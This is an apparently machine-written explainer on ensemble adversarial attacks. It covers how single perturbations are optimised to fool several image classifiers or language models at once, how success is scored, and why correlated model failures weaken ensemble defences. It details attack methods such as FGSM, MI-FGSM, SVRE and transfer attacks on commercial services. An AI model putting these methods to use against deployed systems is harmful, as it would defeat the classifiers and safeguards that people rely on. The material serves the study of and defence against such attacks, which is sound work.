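# Success of Ensemble Adversarial Attacks as the Number of Target Models Grows

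## What does it mean to fool many models at once?

An ensemble adversarial attack searches for one altered input that makes several machine-learning models err at once. The models may be image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, language models, or models that process both pictures and text. Attackers want such inputs because an input that fools several models they can access may also fool one they can't. Defenders worry about them because running several models side by side only helps if the same input seldom fools them all. Adding models can therefore raise or lower an attacker's success, depending on whether success means fooling an inaccessible model or fooling every model in the set.

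### The basic attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The classifier labels the original correctly but gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

"Slightly" means within the attack's perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change). A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8 steps. Eight steps is about 3% of the full range, but the attacker may change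 all the numbers at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. For text, researchers often count how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

The usual way to find a harmful change runs through the loss, a number that grows as a model's output moves away from the correct one. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value moved a little. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

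x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A targeted attack must produce the wrong output the attacker chose beforehand, so it lowers the loss for that label instead. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 999 labels satisfy an untargeted attack and only one satisfies a targeted attack.

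All of this needs white-box access, which, unlike black-box access, includes the model's weights and gradients. Papers differ on how to classify an attacker who can query the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this attacker "gray-box" in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, while Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count queries as black-box access in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. An attacker without gradients can use another model's gradients instead.

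### Transfer from one model to another

Borrowing works because adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the first report of adversarial examples. They split a set of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Distortions just large enough to fool the first network every time fooled the second 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), the second network was fooled 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

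In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found that adversarial examples transfer between quite different kinds of model. A decision tree, for instance, misclassified 87% of the examples they had built against a logistic regression. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train a substitute for each. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the examples built against its substitute, and Google's misclassified 89%.

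Targeted attacks, however, rarely transferred from one model to another. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five ImageNet classifiers (three sizes of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each image, they chose a target label far in meaning from the true one. An attack built on one network always made that network predict the target label, but it made any other network do so only 0 to 4% of the time. Allowing a larger distortion barely raised the transfer rate.

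To remedy this, they attacked several networks together. They supposed that an image that stays adversarial for several models is more likely to be adversarial for one more. They averaged the output probabilities of four networks, searched for an image that made the average favour the target label, and tested it on the fifth network, the held-out target, which the attack never used. They repeated this with each of the five networks held out. The table compares these results with their single-network attacks at about the same distortion.

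| Network | Attacked alone | Attacked together with three others | Held out, attack built on one other network | Held out, attack built on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 98% | 74–90% | 1–5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 98% | 76–87% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 68–83% | 0–2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 97% | 97–99% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 97% | 63–77% | 0–1% | 11% |

Success on the held-out network rose from almost nothing to between 11 and 46%, but success on most of the attacked networks fell. Only VGG-16 was as easy to fool in the ensemble as it was alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their objective, which rewards a high average but does not push each network to the target. They also found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, so a small step that helps fool one network has little effect on another.

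Untargeted attacks were far easier than targeted ones. When images were built on a single network, another network still classified 5 to 39% of them correctly. Building them on four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to at most 6%, with less distortion, and each of the four attacked networks misclassified all 100 images.

The team then uploaded its targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data it did not know. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the images built on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those built on four networks. The share given labels close to the chosen target rose from 2% to 18%. The researchers judged the labels themselves, and the four-network images were also more distorted (a root-mean-square change of about 31 steps per colour value, against 24), so the extra networks may not explain the whole increase. Both levels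 of distortion are well above what a budget of 8/255 permits.

### Three quantities that depend on the number of models

The table above mixes two quantities that answer to different counts of models.

Joint success is the share of inputs for which a single perturbation fools all K models under attack. With a fixed perturbation budget and a perfect search, adding models can never raise joint success, because a perturbation that fools five models also fools any four of them. Real searches are imperfect, and their success depends on the algorithm that combines the models.

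Transfer success is the success rate on a held-out target, and T is the number of surrogate models, whose gradients the attacker uses. Logic alone does not determine whether transfer success rises or falls as T grows. It rose in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but *What's in the box?!* (2021) describes a set of four models, meant to share as few weaknesses as possible, where it stayed low. Attacks on one, two, three or all four models reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every model the attacker had used, while accuracy stayed high on those left out. The paper also plots average accuracy over the whole set. That average would fall with each model the attacker adds even if transfer never improved, because more of the set is then under direct attack.

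An attacker may also send different inputs to different models. We then measure how many inputs the attacker needs to break a fixed pool of M models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a pool of eight language models takes 5.4 inputs on average to break.

### Four ways to score the same attack

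Even with K fixed, "the success rate" can mean several things. Suppose an attacker makes one perturbation for each of five images and tests each perturbation on four models. The data are invented, and a 1 means the model made an error.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
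| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | |

- Average success is the mean of the four rates, or 14 errors out of 20 trials: 70%.
- Majority success is the share of images that fool more than half of the models. Images 1, 2 and 3 do: 60%.
- Success on the hardest model is the rate for D: 40%.
- Joint success is the share of images that fool all four. Only image 3 does: 20%.

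The success rate also depends on how many models an attack must fool. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it fools at least half of the surrogates, and by that rule every image in the table is a success. Fooling a majority of models does not always defeat a system in which the models vote. If three of five models err but each picks a different wrong label, the correct label still wins with two votes.

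Real experiments show the same kind of gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attacked four digit classifiers together by averaging their losses. Success on the individual models was 99%, 100%, 59% and 65%, an average of 81%, but joint success was 48%. The gap can also appear when no model is much harder to fool than the rest. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023), the same sort of attack on four image classifiers, at a budget of 8/255, fooled each of them between 47% and 49% of the time. The average was 48%, but joint success was 28% because the attack fooled different models on different images.

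That paper calls the joint figure its most important metric. Many others report only an average across models. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks, and its tables list a rate for each model and an "Average", but no joint rate. The average includes the model that the attacker used. For one basic iterative attack, the success rate is 99.6% on that model and averages about 21.7% on the other twelve, which gives a reported average of 27.7%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports one mean accuracy over 32 pairs of surrogate and target. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, adds the median, standard deviation and range. These show whether some models resist better than others, but not whether the same inputs fool them all.

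Papers also differ in which inputs they count. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so that the detector's ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. The equivalent rule for joint success is to keep only inputs that all K models classify correctly, as Liu and colleagues did. This set shrinks as K grows, and the remaining inputs are probably the easy ones, so success rates for two models and for eight may be measured on different images. The definition of transfer also varies. Papernot and colleagues count every input on which the target's prediction changes, while *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts only those that the source model also misclassifies.

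Where a paper lists a rate for each model on the same inputs, a reader can put limits on the joint rate. It is at most the lowest single rate. It is at least the sum of the rates minus (K − 1), or zero if that is negative, because the share of inputs on which the attack fails against at least one model cannot exceed the sum of its failure rates on the individual models. In the invented table these limits are 0 and 40%. When Liu and colleagues held out ResNet-152, their targeted attack reached 76%, 70%, 97% and 76% on the four networks it used. They did not report a joint rate, which could be anywhere from 19% to 70%.

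## How much harder should each additional model make the attack?

How much harder each additional model makes the attack depends mostly on how much the attacked models have in common. If their weaknesses are unrelated, each extra model uses up more of the perturbation budget until none is left, but if the weaknesses overlap even slightly, the size of the perturbation needed to fool all the models can level off. Simple mathematics makes both statements precise, assuming the attacker always finds the best perturbation when one exists.

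### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Its normal is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and its margin m is the distance from the input to the boundary. The shortest way across is along the normal, but a perturbation in another direction also crosses if its component along the normal exceeds the margin. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves a version of this condition for every commonly used norm.

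Suppose an attacker faces K linear classifiers, all with margin m, and measures changes by the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Let u₁, …, u_K be their normals, each of length 1 and pointing from the input towards the boundary. Suppose also that every pair has the same inner product ρ, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A perturbation δ reaches all the boundaries if

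uᵢ · δ ≥ m for every i.

Adding up the K conditions gives (u₁ + … + u_K) · δ ≥ Km. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the length of δ is at least Km divided by the length of the summed normals. The square of that second length is K + K(K − 1)ρ, since each normal contributes 1 and each ordered pair contributes ρ. Therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ m · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

A step along the sum of the normals has exactly this length when it reaches all K boundaries at once, so no shorter perturbation reaches them all. The table gives this length as a multiple of the margin.

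| Attacked models (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 6.27 | 2.96 |
| Limit as K grows | none | 10 | 3.16 |

When the models' normals are perpendicular, the length of the perturbation grows as √K, so the second model adds 41% to it and the 64th adds 0.8%. When the normals have any positive similarity ρ, the length levels off at m/√ρ. A similarity of 0.01 makes almost no difference with eight models, but it limits the perturbation to ten margins no matter how many models the attacker faces.

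Measured similarities fall in this range. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogate models and those of held-out models, which would put the cap at about 6.5 margins. The average among the surrogates themselves was 0.185, which would put the cap at 2.3. The 0.185 may be too high, because including each model's perfect similarity to itself would sharply raise the average over a small set.

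But a gradient only describes the slope at one point, and the decision boundaries of neural networks curve. Liu and colleagues, who found nearly perpendicular gradients, also plotted how several ImageNet networks label the images on a plane that contains VGG-16's gradient direction. The networks' boundaries on that plane lined up well, and moving along VGG-16's gradient soon made the other networks misclassify the image too. Gradients at the starting image can therefore understate how similarly the models behave a short distance away.

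Real models also have unequal margins. If their normals are perpendicular, the length of the perturbation the attacker needs is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so the most robust model largely determines it. For example, if one model has a margin of 5 and seven others have margins of 1, fooling the robust model takes a perturbation of length 5, and fooling all eight takes one of length 5.66, which is 13% longer.

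The required perturbation size also depends on the norm. If classifiers use sets of pixels that don't overlap, their normals are perpendicular, so the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool all K grows as √K. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every pixel by the full limit, so fooling all K classifiers takes no larger a perturbation than fooling the hardest one. Accurate classifiers can rely on different pixels. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), linear classifiers of handwritten digits each put weight on only a random subset of the pixels, and all of them exceeded 97% accuracy. If the limit is too small to fool every model, finding the largest subset that one perturbation can fool is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

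### Models whose gradients oppose each other

When ρ is negative, the perturbation needed to reach all K boundaries is more than √K times the size needed for one. At ρ = −1/(K − 1) the normals sum to zero, and no perturbation reaches all the boundaries. This happens with two models when their normals are opposite, and with three when their normals are 120 degrees apart in a plane.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) analysed the case of two models in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*. They first considered perpendicular gradients and found that an attacker who follows the average of the two must double the step size. The average is shorter than either gradient by a factor of √2, so the perturbation itself grows only by √2, consistent with the formula above. They judged this too weak a defence because the original perturbation is already imperceptible.

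They showed that if two models' gradients have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions, no single step along a mixture of them can lower both models' confidence in the correct label. The proof treats the models as linear near the input, so an attack that takes many steps around curved boundaries might still succeed. They also found it hard to train two networks to have exactly opposite gradients.

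The gradients of a larger set of models can't oppose each other much on average. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) gives −1 as the ideal cosine between two models' gradients, because their adversarial regions then don't overlap. But the average cosine over all pairs of K models can't be below −1/(K − 1), which is −0.14 for eight models and −0.016 for 64.

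### How many attack directions do models share?

A generous budget leaves room for several quite different attacks on the same image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many. They asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations, each within an ℓ2 budget of ε, raise a model's loss by at least γ. Let g be the loss gradient and let

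α = γ / (ε‖g‖),

which is the required increase as a fraction of the largest increase the budget allows. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) The maximum number of perturbations is 1/α², rounded down, unless the input has fewer dimensions than that. The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. The squared components of a vector of length 1 along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each successful direction takes up at least α² of that total.

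For a linear classifier, α is the margin divided by the budget. A budget of twice the margin allows 4 perpendicular attacks, and one of ten times the margin allows 100.

Combining this result with the formula for K classifiers gives a limit on the attacks that fool all of them. The number of perpendicular attacks is at most

(ε/m)² · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

With a budget of ten times the margin, 100 directions fool a single model, but at most 12 fool eight perpendicular models at once, and at most 1 fools 64. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 21 directions for eight models and 11 for 64, and it never drops below 10, however many models are added.

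Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing perturbations of length up to 5 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. They used two fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. On average they found 44 perpendicular attacks per image on the first network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled the second network. A random mixture of the 44, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space would normally share no direction, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance.

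The figure of 25 dimensions is specific to that pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, the team found 15 directions on the first, and only about 2 carried over to the second. Random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. Neither experiment shows how many directions would work against three or more models.

The same researchers also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, one MNIST network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from a second network's boundary. Continuing in the same direction until both networks err therefore adds at most about 20% to the perturbation's length, compared with 41% for two perpendicular linear classifiers. When the second network had trained on adversarial examples, the gap widened to 0.63, still small compared with a perturbation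 budget of 5.

Such overlap isn't inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can use it to separate the digits perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one no longer fooled the other. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

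### Counting the regions around an image

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) used a counting argument to estimate how many images an attacker can push to chosen labels by adding the same perturbation to each. Fort assumed that every image has N regions within reach, that the classifier confidently assigns some label in each region, and that the regions around one image are arranged independently of those around another.

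With C possible labels, a perturbation that lands in some region for every image gives the right label on one image with probability 1/C, and on all n images with probability (1/C)ⁿ. The attacker can expect at least one of the N regions to work as long as N(1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, so

n_max ≈ log N / log C.

Controlling one more image takes C times as many regions. Fort's attacks controlled about 160 images at once with 1,000 labels, which would make N about 10⁴⁸⁰, although the distortions were well above 8/255.

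Fort derived this for many images and one model. Applying it to one image and many models is an inference, but the algebra carries over if each model divides up the input space independently. An attacker who wants a chosen label from every model could then fool about log N / log C of them. More generally, if a share q of the regions produces the error the attacker wants, the limit is log N / log(1/q). A targeted attack with 1,000 labels has q = 0.001. If half the regions would do, the attacker could fool about ten times as many models with the same N. Suitable regions for a targeted attack can be scarce. On the planes that Liu and colleagues plotted, 97.9% of the ImageNet labels did not appear.

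The formula's weak point is its assumption that the models' regions are unrelated, which the shared directions on MNIST contradict. If the regions overlap, one perturbation could fool more models than the formula allows.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports a similar capacity in language models. When an attacker alters a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls. Dictating one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input across a hundredfold range of model sizes, and the ratio was similar for attacks on the tokens themselves. If unrelated models each needed their own share of the input, fooling K of them would take K times as many bits. This is again an extrapolation, because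 the experiments attacked one model at a time.

### Inputs that nobody optimised against the models

An input may also be an ordinary hard question, or an adversarial example that someone built on other models. Suppose it fools any given model with probability p. If the models fail independently, it fools all K with probability pᴷ, which is about 0.1% for p = 50% and ten models.

This calculation treats all inputs alike. Suppose instead that inputs differ, and let θ be the share of a large population of models that a particular input fools. That input fools K randomly chosen models with probability θᴷ, so joint success over all inputs is the average of θᴷ, written E[θᴷ]. The next table compares three invented populations of inputs, in each of which a single model errs half the time.

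| Models (K) | θ = 0.5 for every input | θ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | θ = 1 for 20% of inputs, 0.375 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 20% |

The first column of percentages is the independent case. In the second, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so joint success is the integral of θᴷ over that range, which is 1/(K + 1). The third never falls below 20%, because a fifth of the inputs fool every model. An attacker who tries inputs at random until one fools all ten models would need 1,024 attempts on average in the first case, 11 in the second and 5 in the third.

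Here, data on pairs of models would be a poor guide to joint success against larger ensembles. The evenly spread population has the higher joint success rate with two models, but the other population's rate is more than twice as high with ten. For large K, the joint success rate depends almost entirely on how many inputs have θ close to 1.

The idea comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote over the outputs. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined θ as the proportion of programmers whose versions fail on a given input. They proved that failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. For two versions, the joint failure rate exceeds the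 rate predicted under independence by the variance of θ.

Even a small variation in θ can matter. In one of their invented examples, a version fails on one input in 5,000 on average, and no input makes more than 10% of versions fail. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, but because θ varies across inputs, it takes seventeen.

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that adding versions makes a majority vote less reliable on any input that defeats more than half of them. The same holds for adversarial inputs. An input with θ = 0.6 fools a majority of five models 68% of the time but all five only 8% of the time. As the number of models grows, the chance of fooling a majority approaches 100% and the chance of fooling all of them approaches zero.

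Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which were run on a million random inputs. Each version was correct on more than 99% of them. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

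Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Joint failures occurred on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote of three.

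### Do AI models fail independently?

Most of the measurements concern ordinary mistakes. They test the assumption behind pᴷ, but they don't measure how often adversarial examples fool several models, since an attack on one model may exploit a quirk that no other model has.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

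This measures agreement between models that have already failed, while θ concerns how often they fail together. The two can differ greatly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. Agreement on the wrong answer matters more for a vote. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

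Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to measuring joint failure. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, all 20 firms would reject an applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. In fact about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

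Joint failures are also common in medicine, at least on hard cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems that read both text and images on 32 unusual patient cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts (pass or fail), only slightly above the 66.8% expected under independence. Yet all seven failed on 11 cases. If they had failed independently and at equal rates, the 66.8% figure would imply about six. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) also found, across several datasets with three models each, that all three succeeded or all three failed more often than independence would predict.

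*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the dependence between models to the questions themselves, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Fifteen small models each made several rough numerical estimates per question. One model's repeated answers varied independently around its average for the question. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. A faulty answer key can also make all models seem to fail together, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

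In the largest test of joint failure, Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used every pair separately predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 5.2% estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above both predictions. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail.

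## How is one perturbation optimised against many models?

The limits on perturbation size in the last section assume that the attacker finds the best perturbation whenever one exists, but real attacks follow gradients. An attack on several models must combine their gradients, which rarely agree, into one change to the input. How it combines them determines which models make errors.

### What to average

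A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. An attack on K models can average the probabilities, the logits or the losses. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, set out all three:

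- Probabilities: J = −log( (1/K) Σ pₖ(y) )
- Logits: J = −log softmax( (1/K) Σ lₖ ), read off at label y
- Losses: J = (1/K) Σ −log pₖ(y)

Here pₖ and lₖ are the probabilities and logits of model k, and the sums run over all K models. An untargeted attack sets y to the correct label and raises J, while a targeted attack sets y to the attacker's chosen label and lowers J.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Five models must classify a picture of a cat as "cat" or "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". After a few steps, models A to D each give "dog" a probability of 88%, while model E gives it 0.7%. Averaging the probabilities gives "dog" 71%, and averaging the logits gives it 65%. Both averages favour "dog", so an attack that stops once the averaged output is wrong would stop here, even though E still answers "cat".

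A model's lead is its dog logit minus its cat logit, which is +2 for A to D and −5 for E. The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the five leads. Continuing the optimisation may not increase E's share of the total weight much. The table gives that share for each objective.

| What the attack averages | E's share if it lowers the loss for "dog" | E's share if it raises the loss for "cat" |
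|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Logits | 20% | 20% |
| Losses | 68% | 0.2% |

Averaging probabilities gives E almost no influence, because E is so confident that small changes in its logits barely change its probability. The attack can push A–D to 100% and the average to 80%, but then stalls because almost no gradient is left. Averaging logits always gives E a fifth of the weight, but the attack can keep improving its objective by making A–D even more confident. Averaging losses concentrates a targeted attack on E, whose loss is still large and steep. An untargeted attack instead keeps pushing A–D, because the loss for the correct label has no upper limit and rises fastest on models that already err.

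In a similar case from their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran a plain ensemble attack with a target label for 300 steps on four networks. It succeeded 99.7%, 99.7% and 98.9% of the time on three of them but only 40.4% on VGG-16. The attack therefore can't have succeeded on all four networks at once more than 40.4% of the time, although its average success rate was 85%.

For untargeted transfer attacks, Xiong and colleagues average the models' logits, citing earlier evidence that this works better than averaging probabilities or losses. Most of the later attacks also average logits.

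### Momentum

Many ensemble attacks build on MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published in 2018. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along the total:

g ← μ · g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x ← clip( x + α · sign(g) )

The norm ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so dividing by it gives each step's gradient about equal weight. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at the usual value of 1 they don't fade at all. The step size is α, and "clip" brings the image back within the budget. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255. These formulas are for an untargeted attack; a targeted one subtracts the step.

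Momentum keeps the attack moving in persistent directions despite brief reversals in the gradient. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 5, then −2, then 4, in arbitrary units. Without momentum, the pixel value goes up, down and up again. With momentum, the running totals are 5, 3 and 7, so the value goes up all three times.

Momentum greatly improves transfer. Xiong and colleagues took four ImageNet networks, attacked three by averaging their logits, and tested the resulting images on the fourth. Average success on the held-out network was 63% without momentum and 84% with it.

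### Gradient conflict

Suppose T surrogate models have gradients of length 1 and every pair has inner product ρ. Their mean then has length

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/T).

This is the reciprocal of the last section's formula for the perturbation that K linear classifiers require, measured in margins. If the gradients are perpendicular, the mean of four has length 0.5 and the mean of 30 has length 0.18. If ρ is 0.1, the lengths are 0.57 and 0.36, and the mean never gets shorter than 0.32, however many gradients are averaged. Researchers call this partial cancellation "gradient conflict".

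MI-FGSM still moves the pixels by α when the mean gradient is short, because it rescales the gradient and then keeps only its signs. But the step is less effective against each model. Near the starting point, a step along the mean changes each model's loss by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/T) times as much as an equally long step along that model's own gradient. With 30 perpendicular gradients, that is 18% as much.

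Real gradients can be even closer to perpendicular than the last section's measurements suggest. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine of 0.0062 between the gradients of three surrogates and 0.0055 with four. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) found that models with similar designs have more similar gradients, and that gradients differ most between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together.

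Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how gradient conflict grows with the number of surrogate models. They ran ten attack steps on randomly chosen images with 1 to 30 surrogates and recorded the magnitude of the averaged gradient. With MI-FGSM, the magnitude fell towards zero as they added surrogates, which they describe as complete stagnation. They suspect that the gradients of ordinarily trained models have little meaningful content and point in random directions.

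Gradients pointing in random directions would not alone produce that result, because the mean of 30 perpendicular gradients keeps 18% of their length. Either the gradients opposed each other or each one had become shorter by the tenth step, as can happen when an attack is close to succeeding. "Stagnation" is also too strong a word, because in the same paper MI-FGSM's success on held-out models kept rising as surrogates were added. It rose more slowly than the success of attacks designed to reduce conflict, which grew with the logarithm of T.

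### Following the average more steadily

Xiong and colleagues designed their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), to reduce the effect of differences between models' gradients. Each step has three parts:

1. The attack computes the mean gradient ḡ of all the models at the current image x.
2. It copies the image and takes M trial steps on the copy, x̃. Each trial step picks one model k at random and uses the gradient ∇Jₖ(x̃) − (∇Jₖ(x) − ḡ).
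3. It discards the copy and moves the original image once, using the momentum that the trial steps built up.

The bracketed term in part 2 is the difference between model k's gradient and the mean gradient at the original image. Subtracting it removes most of what is specific to model k, so one model can be used in place of the whole ensemble. The result, averaged over the random choice of k, is the mean gradient at the copy.

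If the gradients were the same at x and x̃, the two terms for model k would cancel and every trial step would use ḡ. Any gain SVRE has over plain averaging must therefore come from looking ahead along a curved loss surface, not from making the models agree more.

In the original experiments, SVRE raised average success on the held-out fourth network from 63% to 79% without momentum and from 84% to 94% with momentum. It added about one point to the strongest base attack, which already reached 97%. Success on the attacked networks was close to 100% with or without SVRE.

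With four models and 16 trial steps, SVRE also computes 36 gradients per step, compared with 4 for plain averaging. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran plain averaging for more steps, up to the same total of 360 gradients. Plain averaging's success on held-out models fell, which suggests that the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogates.

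### Looking for places where the models agree

The common weakness attack (CWA), which *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* introduced, tries to reduce the conflict itself. Write Lₖ for a loss that falls as model k gets closer to the error the attacker wants, and let cₖ be the low point of Lₖ nearest to the current image x. Near that point,

Lₖ(x) ≈ Lₖ(cₖ) + ½ (x − cₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (x − cₖ),

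where Hₖ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how sharply the loss curves. The last term is small if the loss is flat or if x is close to cₖ. The paper shows that the term's average over models is at most the average size of Hₖ times the average squared distance to cₖ, provided that curvature and distance are uncorrelated. It calls an input that does well on both counts a common weakness.

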